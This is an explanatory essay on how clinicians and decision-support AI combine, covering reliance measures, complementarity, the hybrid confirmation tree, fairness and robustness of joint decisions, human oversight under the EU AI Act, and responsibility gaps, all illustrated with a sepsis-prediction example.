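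Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures of how well people handle such disagreements in 2023. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, describe them in a review of 22 experiments:

- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of the 24 patients for whom she switches to the software's correct answer.
- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of the 14 patients for whom she holds to her own correct answer.

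The number of correct final decisions is therefore:

56 + (24 × relative AI reliance) + (14 × relative self-reliance)

If she switches to the software's answer for 18 of the 24 patients and keeps her own for 7 of the 14, the pair is right about 56 + 18 + 7 = 81 patients, one more than the software alone. If she keeps her own answer for only 5 of the 14, the pair is right about 79, and the hospital would have done better to let the software decide. The individual accuracy of the clinician and the software is the same in both cases.

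She cannot beat the software just by following it more or less often. If she tossed a coin for each of the 38 disagreements, she would be right in about half of them, for a total of 75 correct decisions. Switching to the software's answer more often at random would raise the total, but only to the 80 she would get by always following it. To do better, she has to be able to tell when the software is wrong.

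### Complementarity and shared errors

Complementarity means that the human and the AI together outperform either one alone, which here requires more than 80 correct decisions. Comparing the pair only with the human can mislead. A supplier could truthfully advertise that its software raised a clinician's accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, even though the software alone would have reached 80.

The clinician would reach the upper bound of 94 by resolving all 38 disagreements correctly. She would still be wrong about the six patients whom both she and the software get wrong, because the software's agreement gives her no reason to reconsider.

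This upper bound depends on how far their errors overlap. A clinician and software that both rely mainly on fever and a fast pulse will tend to miss the same patients. In the next table, only the overlap changes. The clinician's accuracy stays at 70 per cent and the software's at 80 per cent, and her rates of switching and holding stay at 75 and 50 per cent.

| Overlap of errors | Both right | Only software right | Only clinician right | Both wrong | Upper bound | Pair's correct decisions |
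|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 100 | 82.5 |
| As expected if independent | 56 | 24 | 14 | 6 | 94 | 81 |
| Considerable | 64 | 16 | 6 | 14 | 86 | 79 |
| Complete | 70 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 80 | 77.5 |

In the last row, complementarity is impossible because the clinician is never right when the software is wrong. The more accurate of two programs can therefore be the worse purchase. At the same rates of switching and holding, a program with 78 per cent accuracy that made none of the same errors as the clinician would give 81.5 correct decisions, four more than the 80 per cent program in the last row.

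### Following too much and too little

*Over-reliance* means following advice that is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting advice that is right. The clinician who gets 81 patients right over-relies on advice for 7 patients, giving up a correct answer, and under-relies on it for 6, keeping a wrong one.

*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, is a common explanation for over-reliance. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi et al., 2023) reports that researchers noticed this bias when computerised decision aids spread in the 1980s, because users followed advice even when it was clearly wrong. Researchers also identified the opposite problem in accidents where operators had trusted their control systems too little. Bauhs and Cooke (1994) found that giving people information about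 an expert system improved their judgement of its reliability but hardly affected their willingness to take its advice. Well-calibrated trust may therefore not be enough to produce appropriate reliance.

A hospital needs to know whether its clinicians rely on decision-support software too much or too little, because a remedy for one error can worsen the other. A reminder that the software makes mistakes might help a clinician who follows it blindly, but it could lead to deaths if given to one who already ignores most of the software's correct warnings.

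In the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people relied on AI more appropriately when the system made them think before accepting its advice, or when they received a second opinion. Showing them the AI's uncertainty had no clear effect, nor did explanations based on similar examples or on the features behind a prediction. Some studies found that explanations increased over-reliance. Each of these findings comes from only a few experiments.

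People are also less likely to accept wrong advice when the consequences of a mistake are serious relative to the effort of checking, as with an email to their boss. A mistake about sepsis is serious, but a clinician with eleven other patients also has little time to check.

### What each measure captures

Researchers have measured reliance in many ways, which can give very different impressions of the same clinician. The table shows how many of the 22 experiments used each measure, according to Raees and Papangelis, and the value that measure would have for the clinician who gets 81 patients right.

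| Measure | Experiments | Value for the clinician | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 | 81% | Whether her errors come from following the software or rejecting it |
| Agreement with the AI | 8 | 87% | Whether the AI was right |
| Switching after advice | 8 | 25% | Whether the switch was an improvement |
| Over-reliance | 13 | 65% (13 of the 20 wrong answers) | Whether the advice caused the error |
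| Under-reliance | 8 | 7.5% (6 of the 80 right answers) | Whether she already agreed with the advice |
| Relative AI reliance | 10 | 75% (18 of 24) | What she does when only she is right |
| Relative self-reliance | 9 | 50% (7 of 14) | What she does when only the AI is right |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | 5 | 66% (25 of 38) | Which way she tends to err |

Agreement and switching are particularly easy to misread. Suppose two other clinicians also start with 70 correct answers and each switch for 25 patients. One makes 22 good switches and 3 bad ones, and ends with 89 correct decisions. The other makes 14 good switches and 11 bad ones, and ends with 73. Both end up agreeing with the software about 87 patients, so a hospital that counted only agreement would see no difference between them.

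The usual measure of over-reliance also counts cases in which the clinician reached the software's wrong answer on her own. She ended up with that wrong answer for 13 patients, but had already reached it herself for six of them. Schemmer and colleagues designed their two measures to leave out cases where the human and AI agree from the start. As a result, neither measure shows how often the two disagree, so a hospital also needs the underlying counts to calculate the pair's accuracy.

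The table leaves out trust questionnaires because the clinician could give any answers on one and still make the same 100 decisions. Most of the experiments also collected subjective ratings, such as trust or confidence. Raees and Papangelis conclude that these ratings describe people's impressions of a system and do not show whether they rely on it appropriately. For example, people may express high trust in a system because it tends to agree with them. The researchers want studies to distinguish right advice from wrong advice, but find that the field has not yet agreed on how to do this.

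Schemmer's measures also require a record of what the clinician thought before she saw the advice. In 20 of the 22 experiments, participants decided first and could then revise their decision. If a hospital's software displays its estimate as soon as the clinician opens the patient's file, there is no initial decision to compare with the final one. The hospital could ask clinicians to write one down during a trial period, but doing so may change how they respond to the advice, so the results might not apply to their usual work.

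It is also uncertain how far the experiments apply to professionals, since the participants in 20 of the 22 were novices, often crowd workers. Seven experiments used a simulated AI. Measures that sort advice into right and wrong do not fit generative AI well, because a single answer can be partly right. For example, a treatment plan drafted by a language model might include the right drug at the wrong dose and an unnecessary scan, and a clinician might correct the dose but accept the scan. Raees and Papangelis consider this difficulty largely unexplored.

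### When the pair beats both partners

Complementarity seems to be hard to achieve in practice. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), a second paper on Berger's confirmation tree, cites a 2024 meta-analysis in which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that human-AI combinations often perform worse than the better partner alone.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, worked out the exact conditions for complementarity, which they call synergy. They define two properties of how people resolve disagreements:

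- *Human correction* means that when the final decision follows the human against the AI, the AI is wrong more often than right.
- *Algorithmic correction* means that when the final decision follows the AI against the human's first answer, that answer was wrong more often than right.

If the final decision always keeps an answer that the human and the AI agree on, complementarity occurs exactly when both properties hold. If the AI is also more accurate than the human, human correction alone is necessary and sufficient for complementarity.

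When a clinician keeps her own answer against the software's, she makes one more correct decision than she would by always following the software each time she is right to do so, and one fewer each time she is wrong to. If she is right 7 times and wrong 6 times, she makes one more correct decision overall, but if she is right only 5 times and wrong 6 times, she makes one fewer.

Complementarity means that the pair is more accurate than either member alone. Campagner and colleagues formalise appropriate reliance as following good advice and resisting bad advice more often than not, and either can occur without the other. Suppose a clinician and the software are both right about 56 patients, only the software is right about another 24, and only the clinician is right about another 14. If she switches to the software's answer for 14 of the 24 and keeps her own for 8 of the 14, she makes the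 better choice most of the time in both situations. But the pair gets only 56 + 14 + 8 = 78 patients right, fewer than the 80 the software gets right alone, because she wrongly keeps her answer for 10 patients and rightly keeps it for only 8. If she instead switches for only 11 of the 24 but keeps her answer for all 14, she rejects the software's correct answer more often than she switches to it, yet the pair gets 56 + 11 + 14 = 81 patients right.

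People also sometimes reject an answer that both they and the AI gave, for example because the advice prompts them to look at an image again. If these reversals cause a net loss of correct answers, complementarity requires that right holds exceed wrong holds, and good switches exceed bad switches, each by more than that loss.

### Seven clinical datasets

Campagner and colleagues then examined data from seven clinical studies in which medical professionals made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and made a final decision. The AI was real in the X-ray and bowel growth studies and simulated in the other five. The first three columns of figures below give the share of correct answers. The last two give Schemmer's measures, calculated from the paper's counts.

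| Task | Humans alone | AI alone | Together | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 91% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 86% |
| Bleeding risk in bowel videos | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 85% |
| Inflammation in the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 85% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 90% |
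| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 78% |
| Growths in the large bowel | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 64% |

AI advice raised the humans' accuracy in all seven studies, but only in the last three was the pair more accurate than either partner alone. In those three, the humans were at least slightly more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate, and the humans would have done better by always following its advice.

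Campagner and colleagues call this pattern a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI can discourage people from correcting it, but their counts point more towards under-reliance. In the four studies without complementarity, the professionals kept about 85 to 91 per cent of their correct answers when the AI contradicted them, and lost accuracy mostly by keeping their wrong answers too. The radiologists reading knee scans, for instance, kept a correct answer 202 times and a wrong one 238 times. Training them to be more sceptical of the AI would probably have made their decisions worse.

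A strong AI also makes complementarity harder to achieve, purely because of arithmetic. The more often the AI is right, the more disagreements there are in which a person would be wrong to keep their own answer.

Some of the differences are small. In the study of small-bowel inflammation, the professionals made only 21 fewer correct decisions than the AI out of 4,480, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gain of nine percentage points in the X-ray study is the largest of the seven but also the least certain. The paper describes seven orthopaedists and 12 images, which would give 84 decisions if each orthopaedist read each image once, but its counts add up to 288. Most of the improvements came from 38 cases in which the orthopaedists switched to the AI's correct answer. When they rejected an answer that they and the AI had both given, they changed 16 correct answers to wrong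 ones and corrected only 10 wrong ones.

A single hospital would find small effects even harder to detect. In the worked example, the clinician's advantage over the software is one patient in 100, the difference between 7 right holds and 6 wrong ones. The hospital would need about 10,000 cases to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an advantage of that size at the usual 5 per cent significance level. It could detect a serious loss of accuracy much sooner. Fifty wrong holds and 20 right ones would be strong evidence that a clinician was making the software's decisions worse.

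### Rejecting confident accusations

People can be reluctant to accept an AI's judgments even when they know it is accurate. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether written statements about events such as car accidents were truthful. The analysis covered 373 online participants, who each judged ten statements while seeing a fictitious AI's verdict on them. The AI was 89 per cent accurate for one group and 54 per cent accurate for the other. The researchers told participants how accurate the AI was, and a slider showed its confidence in each verdict.

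They measured performance by the *area under the curve* (AUC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen truthful statement gets a higher truthfulness score than a randomly chosen lie. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

| AI | AI alone | People with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 89% accurate | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 54% accurate | 0.54 | 0.57 |

People who had the accurate AI did much worse than that AI alone, and people who had the weak AI did not do significantly better than the weak AI alone. The experiment had no group without AI, so it does not show how much the advice helped. Loconte and colleagues cite earlier research in which unaided laypeople detected lies no better than chance, which suggests that the accurate AI helped its users considerably.

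Participants departed most from the AI when it judged that someone was lying. On a 100-point scale, they moved these verdicts an average of 19 points towards truthful, but moved its verdicts of truthfulness only about 5 points towards deceptive. The more confident the AI was that someone was lying, the further they moved its verdict. This could be partly because people avoid the ends of a scale, which would pull the most confident verdicts furthest towards the middle. However, the AI's confidence did not affect how far participants moved its verdicts of truthfulness, so avoiding the ends of the scale is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

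Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume honesty by default and dislike the social consequences of calling someone a liar. They also found that participants who rated their own ability more highly relative to the AI tended to depart from its judgments more. Acting on a sepsis warning doesn't involve accusing anyone, so that reluctance may not affect clinicians. Overconfidence could still affect them, because a clinician who thinks she is better than the software at spotting sepsis has a similar reason to dismiss its warnings.

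### The hybrid confirmation tree

The hybrid confirmation tree, in which a second clinician settles disagreements between the software and a clinician who has not seen its answer, avoids asking one person to judge when to follow the AI. Berger and colleagues derive a formula for its accuracy. If every clinician is right with probability *h*, the software is right with probability *m* and all errors are independent, the tree is right with probability:

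hm + h²(1 − m) + (1 − h)mh

The three terms cover three cases: the first clinician and the software are both right; only the first clinician is right, and the second clinician supports her; or only the software is right, and the second clinician supports it.

For the 100 patients, *h* is 0.7 and *m* is 0.8. The first clinician and the software both judge 56 patients correctly and disagree about 38. The second clinician judges 70 per cent of those 38 patients correctly, or 26.6 on average. The tree's accuracy is therefore 82.6 per cent, slightly more than the 81 per cent the pair achieved with advice. It needs an average of 1.38 human judgements per patient, because 38 per cent of patients need a second clinician. A majority vote of three clinicians, with the third consulted only if the first two disagree, would be right 78.4 per cent of the time and need an average of 2.42 judgements per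 patient.

The tree loses its advantage over the software alone as the software improves. If the two clinicians are each right 70 per cent of the time, the tree is more accurate only when the software's accuracy is below about 84.5 per cent. With software that is right 95 per cent of the time, the tree reaches 88.9 per cent, because the clinicians sometimes outvote the software and are usually wrong when they do. Even perfect software would not raise the tree's accuracy above 91 per cent. A hospital might still prefer the tree for reasons of accountability, but its decisions would be less accurate.

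Correlated errors also change the result. If the second clinician trained in the same department and always repeated the first clinician's mistakes, the second would side with the first in every disagreement. The tree would then be right about 70 patients, as many as the first clinician alone. Berger and colleagues find that the tree has the best chance of beating both the AI and a majority vote of humans when the AI and the humans are similarly accurate and their decisions are not too strongly correlated.

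They tested it by recombining decisions from six existing datasets. The AI systems ranged from a simple statistical model to image classifiers and a language model.

| Dataset | Cases | People | Gain over a three-person majority vote, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer, images taken with a dermoscope | 100 | 157 | 10.4 |
| Skin cancer, images taken with other cameras | 100 | 145 | 8.5 |
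| Deepfake videos | 54 | 132 | 7.9 |
| Criminal rearrest | 1,000 | 400 | 2.3 |
| Geopolitical events, Hybrid Forecasting Competition | 52 | 111 | 10.4 |
| Geopolitical events, ForecastBench | 422 | 500 | 4.5 |

The tree was more accurate than the majority vote in every dataset and needed 28 to 44 per cent fewer human judgements. But it was less accurate than the AI alone in every dataset, even for rearrest, where the AI was only slightly more accurate than the people.

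The researchers chose the AI's cut-off for a "yes" in each dataset to maximise the tree's accuracy, which could have made the tree look more accurate than it is. However, the differences stayed about the same when they chose the cut-off on some cases and tested it on others. A more serious limitation is that nobody in these datasets knew they were part of a tree. On a real ward, a second clinician who knows she is breaking a tie between a colleague and an AI may tend to side with her colleague.

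The ForecastBench comparison is the only one of the six with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which led that benchmark in March 2025. The human forecasters came from an online research platform and Facebook, so the result provides little evidence about professionals. Newer models have since overtaken Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If people's accuracy stays the same while the AI improves, the formula implies that the tree falls further behind the AI alone.

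### Which errors the pair makes

Overall accuracy counts all errors equally, but missing a case of sepsis is usually worse than giving antibiotics to someone who does not need them. A hospital using the tree can adjust the balance between these errors by changing the software's cut-off. At one extreme, the software flags every patient, so a patient goes without antibiotics only if both clinicians say no. At the other, it flags no one, so a patient gets antibiotics only if both clinicians say yes. In each of the six datasets, Berger and colleagues found at least one cut-off at which the tree caught more true cases and raised fewer false alarms than the human majority vote.

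With ordinary advice, the clinician's reactions also affect this balance. If she readily accepts the software's assessment that a patient is well but questions most of its warnings, the pair will miss more cases of sepsis than the software alone, even if both are equally accurate overall. In the deception experiment, people similarly softened accusations much more than they questioned verdicts of truthfulness.

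### Fairness of joint decisions

A person's decisions about when to override software can also affect some groups of patients more than others. Suppose the software correctly warns about 80 of every 100 patients who develop sepsis, both among those who speak the clinician's language and among those who do not. On this measure, it would meet the EU expert group's fairness requirement. The clinician wrongly dismisses 8 of the 80 warnings for patients who speak her language. She wrongly dismisses 24 of the 80 for the others, because she cannot ask them how they feel and mistakes their confusion for a language problem. As a result, 72 of every 100 patients with sepsis in the first group receive treatment in time, compared with 56 in the second.

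Human review can also reduce unfairness. Suppose instead that the software warns about 80 of every 100 septic patients in the first group but only 60 in the second, because its developers had few records from the second group. A clinician who knows this examines the second group more carefully. She acts on every correct warning and also finds 5 of the 20 cases the software missed in the first group and 20 of the 40 it missed in the second. She therefore treats 85 of every 100 septic patients in time in the first group and 80 in the second, which narrows the gap from 20 patients to 5.

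A fairness test of the software alone would approve the first arrangement and reject the second, although the second is much fairer to patients. A hospital therefore needs to compare groups by the pair's final decisions. It also needs to record the software's answers and the clinician's provisional decisions to find the cause of any gap. If the clinician dismisses correct warnings, the remedy is different than if training data is missing.

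Average accuracy cannot replace a comparison between groups, because an average gain can hide a loss for one group. For the rearrest dataset, Berger and colleagues used human predictions made from case files that left out the defendant's race, and the tree improved accuracy by 2.3 points on average. Leaving out race does not guarantee equal error rates, since other details in a file, such as earlier convictions, can differ between groups. The average gain would also be 2.3 points if 80 per cent of people belonged to a group whose decisions became 4 points more accurate and the rest to a group whose decisions became 4.5 points less accurate.

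### Robustness of joint decisions

Technical robustness tests measure how far the software's accuracy falls when conditions change, but the effect on patients also depends on whether the clinician notices the drop. Suppose a laboratory changes its equipment and the software's accuracy drops from 80 to 60 per cent. If the software's and the clinician's errors are still independent, both are now right for 42 of the 100 patients, only the software for 18, and only the clinician for 28.

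If she keeps switching for 75 per cent of the patients about whom only the software is right, and holding for 50 per cent of those about whom only she is right, the pair gets 69.5 patients right on average. That is 11.5 fewer than before and slightly worse than if she had ignored the software. If she becomes suspicious and switches for only 25 per cent but holds for 90 per cent, the pair gets about 72 right. The second pair is more robust, since the software is equally bad in both cases.

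The deception experiment gives some idea of how far people can compensate for a weak AI. The accurate AI's AUC was 0.36 higher than the weak one's, but people using the accurate AI scored only 0.19 higher than those using the weak one. Human judgement therefore roughly halved the difference. This was partly because people did not make full use of the accurate AI, so a small difference between the groups is not necessarily a good sign.

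Participants in that experiment also knew how accurate their AI was. A clinician would probably not know that new laboratory equipment had made her software worse, so she might follow its advice as readily as before. A hospital could test for this in a training session with past records. It would lower the software's accuracy halfway through without telling the clinicians, then count how many wrong answers they accept before they become suspicious.

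## Authority, oversight and responsibility

A clinician who notices that new laboratory equipment has made the software worse can protect her patients only if she can act on what she has noticed. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) define human oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, who typically has the authority to influence what it does. They take its main purpose to be reducing risk, and consider an overseer effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

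### What the clinician needs

*Causal power* means that the clinician can affect the outcome that matters. A stop button that does not work gives her only what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. They distinguish this from an option that is real but unattractive, such as halting a whole production line. Time pressure can turn a real option into a pseudo-option. If the software sends each order to the pharmacy 20 seconds after displaying it, a clinician at another patient's bedside has no power over that order.

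*Epistemic access* means that she knows enough about her situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each possible intervention would do. Her knowledge does not have to be perfect. On the ward, she needs the facts that observability calls for, such as the age of the blood results, and she needs to know the risks of delaying antibiotics. A few seconds per warning may be too little time to learn these things. Seeing the estimate before she has examined the patient can also draw her attention to the signs that fit it.

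A lack of power may make people feel they know less. In a drone-crash experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These are perceptions, so they do not show that the overseers actually knew less.

*Self-control* means that the clinician can choose any available course of action and follow through with it. Severe lack of sleep can take this away. At three in the morning, she could have a working override and all the relevant information on her screen and still be too tired to use either. Boredom can take it away too. If the AI's estimates have been right for weeks, she may stop checking them, which psychologists call learned carelessness.

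*Fitting intentions* means that the overseer wants to reduce the risk while giving suitable weight to other people's interests. Conflicting duties can weaken these intentions. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who has to hire the best candidates and also check the hiring software for unfairness. Similarly, a clinician under orders to free up beds has a reason not to question a low estimate.

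The effort of overriding the software can also weaken the clinician's intentions. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after each override may not override when they think they could not explain the decision well. Suppose the report takes ten minutes and the clinician disagrees with the software about six patients in a night. She would spend an hour on reports that she could avoid by agreeing with the software. Her doubts about a patient who "just looks wrong" are also the hardest to put in writing. The hospital could reduce this imbalance by asking for one line of reasoning whether she accepts or rejects an estimate.

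Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together sufficient for moral responsibility. An effective overseer is therefore a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. All four conditions are matters of degree, and how much of each is enough depends on the setting.

The definition is hard to dispute, partly because it assumes much of what has to be shown. Someone who knows enough to prevent a harm, is able to prevent it and wants to will usually do so. Experiments are needed to find out whether a real clinician can know enough about software that usually predicts sepsis better than she does.

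### Oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, meaning the companies that develop AI systems or put them on the market, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As Sterz and colleagues quote the Act, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
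- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop.

These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances". The provider must also identify suitable oversight measures for the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system. Under Article 26(2), the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The developer of the sepsis software would therefore have to provide a working override, and the hospital would have to ensure that the clinician on duty knew how to use it and had permission to do so.

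The list covers causal power and epistemic access fairly well but barely covers intentions. Sterz and colleagues point out that it also omits the system's input. A clinician can interpret an output of 35 per cent correctly and still not know that it is based on a contaminated blood sample. None of the five items sets a minimum amount of time for oversight, either. If a hospital left one clinician to check forty warnings an hour, a patient's lawyer would probably have to argue that the clinician lacked the "support" Article 26 requires.

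The high-risk duties did not yet apply in October 2026. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which appeared in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July, postponed them. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates are:

| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
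| Systems embedded in products that EU safety law already regulates (Annex I, section A) | 2 August 2028 |

Sepsis software would probably count as a medical device and come under Annex I, so the later date more likely applies. Some systems already on the market have a grace period. *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, lists a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which could affect a public hospital.

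European standards bodies are supposed to turn these broad duties into technical detail. In 2024, Sterz and colleagues described this work as at an early stage and limited to a few general guidelines. Following a standard would create only a presumption that a provider had complied, so a court could still find the oversight ineffective. Without a detailed standard, a hospital has to work from the wording of the Act, which does not define "effective".

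### Green's case against oversight rules

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that rules requiring people to oversee these algorithms can do harm because people cannot do what the rules assume they can. He examined 41 policy documents from around the world, most of them laws or bills. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement.

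Restrictions on solely automated decisions are easy to avoid because, read literally, they do not apply once an organisation adds someone who approves every output. European regulators have responded that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, but Green thinks that even real discretion rarely helps. London police who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. American judges often departed from the recommendations of risk assessment software, but typically to detain people it had recommended for release. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

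Policies that call for meaningful oversight usually rely on the power to override algorithms, on explanations and on warnings against excessive trust. Green cites evidence against all three. People tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases, explanations can make people trust wrong advice more, and automation bias persists after training. This is a problem for the AI Act's requirement that overseers remain aware of the bias, because awareness may not change what they do.

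Green also objects that ineffective oversight makes flawed systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult the risk assessment tool COMPAS when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a tool is useless if it is not allowed to change any sentence, since it can only improve sentences by changing some. He thinks the court should have barred judges from using COMPAS if it did not trust the tool enough to let it affect sentences.

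Similarly, a hospital manager who learns that the sepsis software misses a third of cases might buy it anyway because "the doctor always decides". The manager would then have lowered the standard for the software without any evidence that the doctor catches the cases it misses.

### Institutional oversight and the replies to Green

Green proposes *institutional oversight*, which puts the burden of proof on the government agency that wants to use an algorithm. He does not want governments to remove the human and let algorithms run alone. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency must show in writing that the use does not violate fundamental rights, that the decision is suitable for an algorithm and that the algorithm is trustworthy enough for the stakes. If people are to oversee the algorithm, the agency also needs experimental evidence that they can. Green suggests testing laypeople first,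 because that is cheaper, and then the professionals who will do the work. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring how people use the algorithm, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

The public or an elected body then has to approve the plan. Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, under which city departments need the council's permission to use surveillance technology. A hospital could adapt this by having a board that includes patients review the evidence before the hospital buys any software. Public approval would not fix bad evidence, though. A small hospital could not run large experiments by itself, so it would need to share results with other hospitals, even though their staffing may differ.

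Sterz and colleagues accept much of Green's evidence but think it is too early to give up on human oversight. They describe the research as mixed and cite cases in which people caught a system's errors. Green himself mentions an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many mistaken risk scores. When oversight fails, Sterz and colleagues ask which of the four conditions was missing. If the clinician had no time to look at the patient, for instance, her failure does not show that clinicians cannot recognise a wrong estimate.

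*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research into work design, recommends making the overseer's job motivating and satisfying, partly because this could encourage fitting intentions. This is plausible for someone who monitors a system all day, but less useful for a clinician who oversees AI alongside many other tasks, unless the hospital also removes some of those tasks.

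A more technical redesign uses *conformal prediction* to narrow the choice. The software proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. If the set has one answer, the software decides. If it has several, a person chooses among them. Sterz and colleagues report research in which limiting people to the proposed set made joint decisions more accurate on certain tasks. But the limit also reduces people's causal power. With a 95 per cent set, the right answer would be missing in up to 5 per cent of cases, and a clinician who recognised it could not choose it.

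Green acknowledges that better design could help, but he doubts that it can remove the underlying difficulty, which is that organisations usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask those staff to check its predictions. This objection is serious if the clinician has only the software's data, but weaker if she also has information of her own, such as that the patient has recently become confused. Green seems right to demand a test before adoption either way, since the hospital cannot tell from a job description whether its clinicians have such information and use it.

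### Responsibility gaps and meaningful human control

Oversight also affects who is responsible when something goes wrong. A *responsibility gap* arises when a system causes harm and nobody meets the conditions for being held responsible. Philosophers have discussed this problem mainly for autonomous weapons, where the proposed safeguard is *meaningful human control*. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define this term precisely enough to guide designers. They argue that being "in the loop" is not enough, since that also describes a person who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on.

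Their *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of human beings and to the relevant facts. They illustrate a failure with an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Sepsis software would fail in a similar way if it raised its risk estimate whenever a doctor ordered a certain test, whatever the result. It would also fail if it kept ordering aggressive treatment that a patient had refused.

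The condition does not specify whose reasons count. They can be the operator's, a designer's or a lawmaker's, and they can be bad reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue wrong goals, like software that follows a bad contract, so such control is not enough to make it trustworthy.

Their *tracing* condition requires at least one designer or user of the system to be in a position to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. A gap can open when different people meet these two requirements. For example, the developers may know that the estimates become unreliable after a change of laboratory equipment, but believe that safe use is the hospital's responsibility. The medical director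 accepts that responsibility but does not know that the equipment matters. Everyone has acted in good faith, but nobody is in a position to prevent the harm.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also trace responsibility back in time. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but is responsible for having chosen to drink. Similarly, users should check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers should make that check reasonably easy. A clinician who skipped the training on overrides could therefore be responsible for a mistake that she was unable to correct at the time. If the hospital never offered the training, the responsibility traces back to that earlier failure.

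### The moral crumple zone

People may also be blamed unfairly. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology's reputation, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator is the person closest to the accident but may have had little control over it.

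One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators made it worse by shutting off emergency pumps, and within two weeks a front-page headline blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with a pipe involved in the accident. Elish argues that the focus on the operators' mistakes hid the decisions of the designers, managers and regulators.

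The rules for approving technology can produce the same result. Elish discusses the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people. Under certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If it does so and a bad handover still causes an accident, the autopilot has met its standard and only the pilot can have failed. A hospital that tests the software and the clinician separately would also miss failures in how the two work together.

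Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the manufacturer faced the lawsuits. Elish notes that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had found a software fault. Patients' reports of pain were also the operators' only sign that the machine had malfunctioned. She expects operators to become crumple zones mainly after sudden, well-publicised accidents, before anyone has studied the causes.

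In a more recent case that Green describes, police in Detroit wrongly arrested a Black man after an incorrect facial recognition match. The police chief and the companies behind the technology blamed poor investigative work, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The detective could have investigated more carefully, but he had not chosen the system.

### One wrong decision

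Suppose the laboratory replaces an analyser, and the sepsis software starts to misread one of the blood results. At two in the morning, the software lowers its estimate for the woman with the infection from 35 to 6 per cent. The clinician has already examined the woman and thought she looked well, so she continues monitoring and turns to her eleven other patients. By eight the woman is in septic shock, and she survives with permanent kidney damage.

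| | What they can explain | What they can correct | What they should answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Why she did not start antibiotics | This patient's treatment, until it was too late | Whether her examination was good enough |
| Laboratory | What changed, and when | The format of its results | Whether it told the hospital's software team |
| Hospital management | Why nobody retested the software | Its use on every other patient | Buying it, staffing the night shift and skipping the test |
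| Developer | Why the estimate fell, if the hospital kept the data | The fault | Whether it warned hospitals about new equipment |

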